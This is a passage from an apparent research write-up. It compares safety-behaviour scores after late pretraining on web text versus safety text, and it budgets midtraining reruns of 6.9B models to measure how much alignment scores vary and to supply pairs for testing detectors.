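Repeating only the late stages of training would make such tests more informative for modest extra compute. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models whose last 500 million tokens of pretraining were either web text or safety text, and repeats the post-training with three seeds. On one set of harmful requests, the score for lost safety behaviour was 11.8 after web text and 7.2 after safety text, each with a spread of 0.4. The safety text contained only 219 million distinct tokens, so it was repeated to reach 500 million. A single pass over it gave a score of 7.9, so repetition is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

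For the 6.9B models, midtraining covers an eleventh of the tokens, so rerunning it would take roughly 1,800 GPU-hours, or about $3,200. Ten reruns of the baseline's midtraining would cost less than one complete run and would show how much the alignment scores vary when models relearn the multiple-choice format. They would also provide pairs of models trained with the same recipe for testing detectors. Because all ten would share one pretraining run, their spread would probably be smaller than σ. Even so, a spread of more than about 2 points would be enough to undermine the misalignment arm's 6-point gap.
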